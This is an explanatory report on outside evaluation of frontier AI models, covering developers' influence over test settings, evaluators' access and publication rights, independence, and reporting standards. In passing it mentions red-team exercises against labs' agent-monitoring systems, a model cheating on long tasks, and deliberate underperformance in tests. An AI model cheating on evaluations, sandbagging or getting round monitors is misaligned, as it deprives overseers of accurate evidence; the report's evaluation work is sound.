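Even a fair test that imitates a misuser with modest resources goes out of date. On Irregular's tests, the cost per success fell by a factor of 2.7 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. If it fell that much with each new model, an attack that costs $10,000 today would cost about $500 three models later. An evaluator who rules out an amateur because of the price should repeat the calculation for each new model.

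## How much say should the developer have over the settings?

An outside evaluator usually needs the developer's help to test a model well, but the developer has an interest in the result. The developer can affect that result through its advice, the access it allows and its control over what the evaluator publishes.

### The case for the developer's advice

The developer trained the model, so it knows which prompts, tools and ways of handling long sessions work best with the model. An outsider has to discover these by trial and error, often within days. An evaluator who leaves out compaction, for example, can't detect the mistake from the low score alone. OpenAI calls this kind of avoidable weakness a measurement failure, because the score no longer measures the capability being tested.

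In May 2026 OpenAI announced that it was sharing "maximum-elicitation guidance" with evaluators, meaning advice on getting the strongest credible performance within a set budget. It also asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex, because it thinks users are likely to work through Codex and a test that uses only a stripped-down interface may miss what they can do. For METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided a guide to setting up Codex, a version of the model without guardrails, and access to the model's raw reasoning.

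OpenAI calls Codex a "common floor" for tests of its models. Tests should not be limited to Codex, because a developer's product is not always the strongest harness. GPT-5, for example, did no better in Codex than in METR's own harness.

Taking the developer's advice carries little risk in a capability test if the evaluator also runs its own setup and reports the better result. Suppose the model solves 40% of the tasks with the evaluator's setup. If it solves 55% with the developer's setup, the evaluator reports 55%. If it solves only 30% with the developer's setup, the evaluator still reports 40%. Bad advice can't lower the reported score directly, but it can waste time. An evaluator that has five working days and spends two on the developer's setup has three left for its own ideas.

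Developer advice is riskier in other kinds of test. In a comparison, one developer's advice gives its model an advantage unless its rivals' advice is equally good. In a safeguard test, a developer that chose the attacker's settings could pick the ones its filters handle best. The evaluator should take those settings from the description of the misuser, and ask the developer only to confirm that the filters match what customers get. This check matters because a developer can supply a misconfigured version, as OpenAI did for UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5.

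### The developer's incentives

High scores help a developer market its model, but it may benefit from low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, because a high score can oblige it to add protections or delay a release. The effects of the marketing incentive include xAI's chart comparing its model's results from 64 attempts with a competitor's from one, and Meta's use of a special version of Llama 4 on a public leaderboard.

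The effects of the other incentive, to keep scores low, would be harder to see. A developer could leave a useful technique out of its guidance, and an evaluator who had never heard of it wouldn't know that anything was missing. OpenAI has recently done the opposite, since the Codex baseline and the reduced-refusal models it has supplied both tend to raise scores. But an evaluator can't assume that every developer will do the same, or that OpenAI will when a high score would hurt it.

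One partial safeguard is for the developer to state in writing that its guidance includes every method it uses in its own tests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that OpenAI once gave METR a similar statement, saying that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement makes it harder for a developer to withhold a method, because it would have to say something false rather than stay silent, but the evaluator still cannot check whether the statement is true.

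### What evaluators can see and change

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators usually get "black-box" access. They can send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's reasoning, but they cannot examine the model's internal workings. They also tend to get days of access instead of weeks. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

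The paper proposes three levels of access. The table shows what each would let an evaluator do and learn about the settings.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the settings | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send prompts and read answers | System prompt, and the tools and permissions the model has | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| 2 | Also train the model on new data, change how it samples and see token probabilities | Also the sampling parameters and non-public tool configurations | A large jump in capability |
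| 3 | Also examine the model's internal activity and the filters | Also the design of the developer's harness | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

An evaluator at the first level does not learn the sampling parameters or how the developer built its harness, so it cannot fully reproduce the developer's configuration. A developer that allows only this much access and then complains about the evaluator's harness is partly responsible for the problem.

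Limited access can produce false negatives, in which the evaluator misses a dangerous capability. Refusals and filters may hide the capability, and request limits may leave the evaluator with too few answers. An evaluator with only a few days rarely has time to build a harness for the model or rerun tests that failed for technical reasons. Limited access can produce false positives too. An evaluator with no time to repeat a surprising success may publish a fluke, and one who knows little about the safeguards may warn of an answer that a filter would have blocked.

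Token probabilities are an example of how deeper access reduces error. Suppose a model begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" 1% of the time. An evaluator who can only collect replies, and wants to estimate that rate to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence, needs about

n = 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005² ≈ 1,500 replies

An evaluator who can see the probabilities can read the figure from a single request. These probabilities cover only the next token, so they help much less with a long cyberattack, where success depends on thousands of tokens and on how the target responds.

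Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold access. Charnock and colleagues explain that token probabilities can help a rival work out a model's size and design, and that a leaked record of successful bypasses would help attackers. Attackers also target evaluators. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Longer tests also take up the developer's staff time and may delay a release. The model may also change during a 20-day test, so the evaluator ends up studying a different version from the one customers get.

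Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by letting evaluators examine a model through an API while its weights stay on the company's servers, issuing accounts that expire, or having evaluators work on site. An evaluator can deal with late changes to the model by repeating a small part of the test on the final version.

Some outsiders already get longer and deeper access. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Later that year, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. They tested monitoring rather than what a model can do, but they show that a company can host outsiders for weeks.

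### Who decides what gets published

Even an evaluator that freely chooses every setting may be unable to disclose its findings. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots, all conducted under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies and lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

METR had more freedom by June 2026, but OpenAI's communications and legal team still had to review and approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. The post included METR's embarrassing finding about how much the model cheated, so the approval requirement did not block all criticism. Under such a rule, though, readers have to trust that the company did not remove something worse.

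In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside reviewers should be able to publish their main findings without the company editing them, and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But in October Reuters reported, citing two people who knew about the talks, that both companies had sought strict control over publication until at least October 5 (summarised in Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). The companies feared that reviewers working in their offices would expose trade secrets or take them to rivals. They discussed having staff watch the reviewers and banning reviewers from working at two companies at once. A ban would reduce leaks but would also make each evaluator more dependent on one company and less able to compare models.

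Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the evaluators it had worked with before decide on their own methods, findings and publications. But if a firm is new and still getting to know Anthropic's models, the company keeps a right to check and approve its reports. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said that it usually takes out confidential details and that reviewers can disclose when the cuts are large. One of the sources said Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have progressed by October 8.

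A week after that, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams do. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in predefined categories, and it decides what belongs in them. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes Anthropic's examples of these categories: customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

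METR had less freedom over what it could publish in November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. For this post, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader category than those it had described in October. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose that the redactions mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

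A House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make its work hard for others to verify.

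Redactions do not always deprive readers of so much. METR (2026) had judged each of five redactions in its March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. It thought one label was slightly inaccurate, but concluded that publishing the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. The right to comment on redactions worked well in March because little was missing. In November, readers learned from the comments how much they could not check, but they still did not have the evidence.

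The same problem could easily affect disputes about settings. A developer would want to hide a harness that makes its model much better from rivals, so an evaluator who used the developer's best harness might be unable to describe it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evidence about AI risk should be public because the field has no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and standards can't develop from opaque judgments. Her argument applies well to budgets, attempt counts and scoring rules, which outsiders need to know to criticise a method. It is weaker for working exploits or details of biological weapons, because publishing them could cause harm.

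### Is the evaluator independent?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has close social ties to the company, too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

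Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. Revocable access is hard to reconcile with operational independence, because an evaluator that annoys the company could lose the means to do its work.

METR's record counts against the strongest version of this criticism. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also reported about $71 million in new funding commitments in August, which should help with staffing. But Gyges is right that METR can't force Anthropic to do anything.

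Evaluators can have an interest in alarming results too. SPLX sells protection against the weaknesses it reports, and a campaign group such as CCDH benefits from findings that attract attention. Developers can therefore fairly ask to see the settings behind a critical result and to respond to it publicly.

### Do developers act on outside findings?

The best evidence comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), which collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. The study classed 179 findings as significant risks, and for 154 of them (86%) it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

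A response counted only if it was a specific fix, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and the company attributed it to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of the other problems quietly, perhaps because describing the fix would help attackers, so they did not necessarily ignore 86% of the findings. But the figure does mean that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company fixed the problem, rejected the evaluator's settings or did nothing.

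The study documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. The study recommends formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up, modelled on those in industries such as food, drugs and finance. Stephen Casper co-wrote both this study and the paper on evaluators' access, so the two are not entirely independent support for wider access.

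### Ways to settle a dispute

Developers can advise on settings, object to them and reply to results without making the final decision. Several procedures would make this easier, and evaluators have tried most of them at least in part.

The developer and the evaluator can agree in writing on the claim, the settings, the budget and the grading threshold before anyone sees a score, so that neither can change the rules to suit the result. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance when it tested DeepSeek, but it did so alone. METR's review of OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss is a closer precedent for joint work. METR published its recommendations, along with OpenAI's follow-up, in October 2025.

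A developer that agrees to a test in advance can also learn what to prepare for. In a safeguard test, the evaluator should therefore agree on the settings with the developer but keep the prompts secret. A covert test such as GAO's would make little sense if the companies knew about it beforehand.

Running both parties' configurations is more useful once they disagree. If they dispute two settings, the evaluator can test all four combinations, as in this hypothetical example.

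| Harness | Budget | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's | Evaluator's | 40% |
| Developer's | Evaluator's | 62% |
| Evaluator's | Developer's | 48% |
| Developer's | Developer's | 70% |

The developer's harness adds 22 points with either budget, and the developer's budget adds 8 points with either harness, so the harness accounts for most of the 30-point difference. If the score with the developer's harness and the larger budget were 85%, the harness would add 22 points with the smaller budget and 37 with the larger one, and no single number would describe its effect. Ten disputed settings with two options each would mean testing 1,024 combinations, so the parties have to name the few they think matter most.

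METR has done a simpler version of this by running models in both its own harnesses and the developers' products. It also published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol under different rules for scoring cheating. Publishing several estimates can also improve press coverage. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reported the whole range instead of picking one.

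Publishing a response from the developer takes much less work than running a second test. The evaluator could send its findings and settings to the developer, allow perhaps ten working days for a reply, and publish the reply in full. METR and Anthropic have tried something similar. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion about the risk from automated research in Anthropic's February risk report but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic planned revisions, and METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see how METR's opinion changed after the company responded. OpenAI's short statement to a newspaper about CCDH's study did not give readers a comparable record.

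A neutral third party could also read both sides' logs, including the prompts, settings, answers and grades. This would especially help in disputes like the one over o3's mathematics score, which had several possible causes. It would also let a company keep its secrets from the public without asking everyone to trust its own account. This seems to be the least tried remedy. The Commons committee's request to Anthropic came close, but the company refused it. Logs have limits, because reproducing a test may require the model's weights, as Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out in October.

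Outside auditors might eventually fill this role. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before those standards exist. Hiring an auditor also doesn't guarantee that the auditor can see both sides' logs, choose its own settings or publish a result the company dislikes. Anthropic plans to propose, by December 15, ways governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

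## What do the proposed standards require an evaluation to report?

Since July 2025, governments, researchers and developers have published at least eight sets of recommendations for describing a test's settings. None legally binds an independent evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, says the lack of technical standards leads outside assessors to design and analyse their tests differently, which makes the results hard to compare.

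### Authors, scope and legal force

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, has the most legal weight. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary code, prepared by independent experts, that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The commitments apply to developers that sign the chapter, so a campaign group that tests a chatbot on its own initiative has no duties under it.

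In the United States, NIST released draft guidance, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the guidance is voluntary and covers only automated benchmarks. It deals with choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

*Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (AAIMES Network), builds on NIST's draft. The network's members are nine countries and the EU. *Best Practice* is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, and it has more advice than most on elicitation. The network's Canadian member wrote a companion post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which is less detailed but applies to every kind of evaluation.

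*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for how a developer's report should describe benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities. For each criterion, a report earns one point, half a point or nothing. The score measures only the quality of the description, so a report can earn full marks for a badly designed test if it describes the test fully. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents software that collects published results from many sources, puts them in a common format and shows readers which details are missing, but doesn't assign grades.

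The other two texts are advice from developers. OpenAI published its playbook for outside evaluators in May 2026, and Anthropic published *Building strong safety evaluations* that November.

### The EU code and the choice of settings

Appendix 3 of the EU code's safety chapter comes closest to settling whose configuration a test should use. Signatories must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misusers in the risk scenario they are assessing. They must also match the expected context of use, for instance by giving the model the same kind of tools and harness as the products that will include it.

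Suppose a developer sells a coding agent and is assessing the risk that a criminal gang will use its model to write ransomware. The appendix requires the developer's testers to run the model with tools like the agent's. If such a gang could also build a better harness or retrain the model, the testers must be able to do the same. Testing only the developer's recommended settings would not satisfy the appendix.

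The appendix lists ways to improve a model's performance, including more computation during the test, looser rate limits, better tools, prompt engineering and fine-tuning. The testers should also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. The developer has to give them adequate access, which may include the version with the fewest safeguards, and information such as the system prompt.

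The more a developer relies on safeguards when it judges a risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it has to test them, including against jailbreaks and retraining. It also has to consider how likely they are to become less effective later.

Appendix 3 gives no skill level or budget for people who misuse the model, which leaves the developer a lot of room to define the misuser. Two companies could assess the same risk against very different misusers and both claim to have followed the code. The code is more specific about the theft of a model's weights, where it describes one class of attacker as a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months and up to €1 million.

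The public may never learn which misuser a company chose. On request, a signatory has to give the EU's AI Office a detailed description of its evaluations and their results. The signatory publishes only a summary, with sensitive commercial information removed if it wishes, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. A reader might therefore learn that the model passed but not which harness or budget the testers used.

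### What each standard covers

The table compares what six of the texts require or recommend. It leaves out NIST's draft because the network's document builds on that draft and covers the same kind of test. It also leaves out Anthropic's guide because the guide is about a different kind of test.

| | EU code | STREAM | Network | Canadian post | OpenAI | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
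| Claim | Risk scenario | Ability and threat | Purpose and ability measured | Purpose and context of use | Type of claim | Benchmark's goals |
| System prompt | Testers receive it where appropriate | Part of elicitation | Prompt templates | Yes | Part of the harness | Prompt template |
| Sampling parameters | Not named | Part of elicitation | Yes, with reasons | Temperature | Not named | Temperature |
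| Harness | Must match the expected use | Part of elicitation | Mostly out of scope | Not named | Yes | For agents |
| Budget | Must be adequate | Part of elicitation | Attempts and reasoning effort | One attempt or many | Turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost | Output length; limits for agents |
| Safeguards on or off | Tests of both | Yes | Yes, with reasons | Not named | Yes | Not a minimum field |
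| Elicitation record | For the AI Office | Techniques used | Every setting tried or dropped | Not named | Methods used | Not a minimum field |
| Uncertainty | Recommended statistics | Yes, with number of runs | Yes | Confidence intervals | Not listed | Not a minimum field |

The network's document has the strictest rules on record-keeping. Evaluators should write down each change to a prompt or setting, why they made it and how it affected the results. They should also keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and record the model version, the hosting provider and the exact version of the test code. Such records could have narrowed the dispute over o3's mathematics score.

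OpenAI has the most detailed list of what to report about budgets. It also wants evaluators to report how they checked for problems that distort a score. They should say how many answers they lost to refusals, whether the model could have seen the questions in training, and whether any tasks were impossible because of a missing file or a wrong answer key. If they removed successes that came from cheating, they should say which ones and why. But OpenAI's closing reporting list doesn't mention statistical uncertainty, so an evaluator could follow it and still present a chance difference as a real one.

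The Canadian post corrects this omission by recommending confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. A second model's score of 87 could easily be higher only by chance. If the two models were equally good and their results were independent, a gap of at least four points would appear about 43% of the time.

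NIST has since proposed a more refined method in AI 800-3. It uses generalised linear mixed models, which are statistical models that can account for some questions being harder than others. NIST tested the method on 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks, and found that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

Other requirements would help with disputes. The Canadian post recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer and any interest in the result. STREAM's criteria include describing any notable disagreement over what the results mean and stating what evidence would show the conclusion to be wrong. If the developer and the evaluator both stated in advance what evidence would change their conclusions, they would find it harder to explain away a result they disliked.

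### Comparable settings or the best settings

An evaluator who follows the EU code must elicit as much capability from a model as the relevant misusers could, which may take a different harness for each model. This can conflict with the usual practice of ranking models with the same harness.

The network's *Best Practice* partly resolves this by separating how models produce answers from how graders score them. The scoring should always be the same for every model. The prompts and settings should also be the same if the evaluator wants to know how well one particular prompt works on different models. But if the evaluator wants to know the most each model can do, a prompt that works well on one model and badly on another is a poor choice.

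Keeping the settings the same doesn't guarantee a useful comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example. OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory procedures. In OpenAI's version, the models had to pick one correct answer from a list.

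| Version of the test | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the one correct answer | 59% | 59% |
| Identify every correct answer | 35% | 44% |

OpenAI tested o1 and o3 the same way and found no difference. SecureBio later used the harder version, and o3 scored nine points higher than o1. The easier version may have reached its ceiling, where better models can no longer score higher. SecureBio published its recommended method after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI had not ignored its advice. But a reader who saw only the first row would have concluded that o3 knew no more than o1 about this part of virology.

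The network also advises evaluators to check a small set of results against the developer's published scores and to investigate any large discrepancy. This is a good way to catch a faulty host, such as the Azure service that ignored gpt-oss's effort setting. But an evaluator who keeps adjusting the setup until the score matches the developer's has given up some independence. Recording every adjustment, as the network also recommends, would let readers see whether this happened.

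In Evaluation Cards, the software flags any difference of more than 5% between two reports on the same model and test, and lists the settings that varied. Both scores may be correct, for example if they differ only because one laboratory built a harness for the model. The flag is still useful then because it shows readers an elicitation gap.

Some requirements will also need updating because some models no longer accept a temperature setting. Evaluation Cards treats temperature as essential for repeating a test, and the network wants evaluators to justify the temperature they choose. With these models, an evaluator can only report that temperature was not adjustable, and a form that counts this as a missing value would penalise evaluators for something they can't control.

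### Tests that the standards leave out

The network's document is the most detailed government guidance, but it doesn't cover the tests that cause many of the disputes. It excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people with a task, as well as the interpretation of results. It instructs evaluators to report whether safeguards were on and whether anyone tried to bypass them, but gives no guidance on how hard to attack a safeguard.

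The document's scope includes most of the dispute over o3's mathematics score, but not CCDH's test of self-harm answers, UK AISI's attack on GPT-5.5's safeguards or GAO's covert tests. NIST's draft is also limited to automated benchmarks, though CAISI expects to write voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation. STREAM's first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity, but warn that it is not enough for attacks on safeguards or for studies that measure how much a model helps people.

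OpenAI's playbook covers agents and safeguards but leaves open how outsiders should test for misaligned behaviour. A harness that lets a model work for longer may change what the model does wrong, so evaluators would need to watch for different problems. If a model never deletes a file without permission in ten-step tasks, that is weak evidence that it won't in 1,000-step tasks, where it has many more chances to do so and may lose track of its instructions.

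Anthropic's November guide covers part of this missing subject. It defines a safety evaluation as one that measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than a specific ability. Such evaluations include requests for something harmful, such as methods of self-harm, and innocent requests that carry a high risk, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. Under this definition, a test of whether a model could write a working exploit is not a safety evaluation. OpenAI and others treat such tests as central to safety, so Anthropic's advice is easier to combine with OpenAI's than to compare with it.

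The other large gap is in the coverage of consumer apps. The lists from OpenAI, the network and its Canadian member don't include the account holder's stated age, the account's history or its memory setting. Any of these could affect what a chatbot tells a teenager, so an evaluator who tests an app has to add them.

### How often reports leave out the settings

Reuel and colleagues used Evaluation Cards to examine about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, covering 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring measure. To count as repeatable, an ordinary result had to report only two settings, the temperature and the maximum output length. A result for an agent also had to report the harness and the evaluation's plan and limits.

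At least one required setting was missing from 96.5% of the combinations. The temperature was missing from 93.9% and the maximum output length from 95.6%, so at least 93% lacked both. Every agent result lacked the plan and the limits.

Outside evaluators' records contained an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, while developers' records contained none, across 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both had reported a result. Developers who object to an outsider's undocumented settings are therefore often open to the same criticism.

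These figures probably overstate the problem. The software uses data from leaderboards, testing tools and public contributions, so it may miss a temperature that a developer mentioned deep in a long report. Some blanks may also be for models that don't accept a temperature setting. But readers who compare models on a leaderboard see much the same incomplete record.

Reed and colleagues avoided this weakness by reading three full reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They scored each against STREAM's criteria and invited the companies to comment. The reports were among the most detailed available, and all predated STREAM.

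Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one report, and eight were fully met by at least one. No report met nearly as many as 16 for any single test. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its version of a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a test on biological threats. For their best-described tests, the Opus 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19. None of the reports gave full details of elicitation, an example question, or the evidence that would disprove a conclusion about the model's abilities.

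Reed's co-authors also helped write STREAM, so they had an interest in showing that developers needed it. Still, readers need the elicitation details to know whether a low score on a biology test is reassuring.

Outsiders can rarely check one score against another. In Reuel and colleagues' data, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a result from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those gaps may be due to chance, because the 5% threshold doesn't account for random variation, but readers can't tell which ones without knowing the settings.

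### An example of a full report

Suppose an academic team tests Marlow 3, an invented chatbot from an invented company, Ashdown. The team wants to know how often the free app leaves out a serious warning when an adult asks about taking two medicines together. The table shows what the team's report might contain and which objection each entry would answer.

| Item | Entry | Objection it answers |
|---|---|---|
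| Claim | How often the free app omits a serious warning. No claim about the API, deliberate misuse or other chatbots | "Businesses that use our API add their own protections" |
| System | Marlow 3 in the free web app, November 3–7, 2026. New adult accounts in Ireland, with memory off | "They tested the API, not the product" |
| System prompt and sampling | Ashdown's own. The team could not see or change them | "They used strange settings" |
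| Harness and tools | The app's own. Web search left on, as it is by default | "The app would have looked it up" |
| Budget | 200 questions, each asked three times in a new conversation, for 600 answers | "They kept asking until it failed" |
| Safeguards | All on. A filter replaced nine answers, which count as safe | "Our filters would have caught this" |
| Elicitation record | The team tried out wordings on 20 other questions and fixed the final wording on November 1. No jailbreaks | "They chose the wording that made us look worst" |
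| Grading | Two pharmacists graded each answer without seeing the other's grade and agreed on 93%. A third settled the rest | "The grader misread the answers" |
| Result | 72 of 600 answers (12%) omitted a serious warning. 95% interval: 8% to 17% | "It was a fluke" |
| Stricter cut-off | 18 answers (3%) actively recommended a dangerous combination | "Most of these answers were harmless" |
| Interests | A medical charity paid for the test. The team sells no safety products | "They profit from bad news about us" |
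| Developer's reply | Ashdown had ten working days to respond. Its full reply is attached | "Nobody asked us" |
| Withheld | 150 questions, which Ashdown and a government institute have received | "Nobody can check this" |

The three answers to each question tend to agree, so the team cautiously counted each question as one observation. This gives an interval of about 8% to 17%. Treating all 600 answers as independent would have given about 10% to 15%, which would have overstated the precision.

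Ashdown could still reasonably object that the 200 questions are harder than the ones people usually ask, that its app treats long-standing users differently from new accounts, or that it has updated the app since November 7. These objections are narrower than a complaint that the team tested the wrong thing, and Ashdown could support each with its own data.

If the team also wanted to claim that an amateur could use Marlow 3 to plan a poisoning, most of the entries would have to change. The team would describe the amateur and report the kinds of jailbreak it tried, the number of attempts and bans, and whether the safeguards matched those that customers get. A toxicologist would have to judge whether the answers were complete enough to be useful. The 12% figure from the first test would not support this claim, because it comes from people who were trying to stay safe.

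### What an evaluator may withhold

The second report would contain information that the team shouldn't publish. The AAIMES Network's Canadian member says evaluators should be as open as possible but should withhold datasets with dangerous content, attack methods that would help misusers, and test questions that developers might train on.

The right level of detail also depends on who receives the material. An evaluator can describe a jailbreak in general terms to the public, give more detail to a trusted government institute, and give the developer the full method so it can fix the flaw. For example, the public account of UK AISI's attack on GPT-5.5 lets readers judge how serious the weakness was without giving them enough detail to copy the attack.

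STREAM shows how to do the same for a single test question. In one of its invented examples, the pathogen and the laboratory steps are blacked out of a question about modifying a pathogen. The report still includes the approximate length of the missing passages and a note that the question is slightly harder than the typical one in the test, so readers can tell how demanding the task is without learning how to carry it out.

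Harmless test questions can still need protection, because a developer might train on them, even by accident. Releasing only half the questions may not prevent this, because a developer could use them to generate thousands of similar ones for training. The Canadian post therefore concludes that evaluators may have to withhold a large part of the test. In the Marlow example, the team publishes 50 questions and keeps 150 private.

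Commercial secrecy is harder to justify. The Canadian post's list doesn't include it, but the EU code lets developers remove sensitive commercial information from their public summaries. Anthropic keeps some safety information private because it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, because it is commercially sensitive. It offers evaluators such as METR deep access instead of publishing this information.

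Few of the disputed settings qualify as secrets, but a developer's best harness might. If so, the evaluator could describe it in general terms, give the budget, and publish a second score that others can reproduce using a public harness.

OpenAI makes its whole list of details subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns" and doesn't say who should check whether a concern is genuine. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, handles this better. A developer loses no points for leaving out a sensitive detail if it has given the detail to an independent party, such as a government institute, and the report includes a statement from that party. The statement would be most useful if the party listed what it saw and said whether the missing details would change the conclusion.
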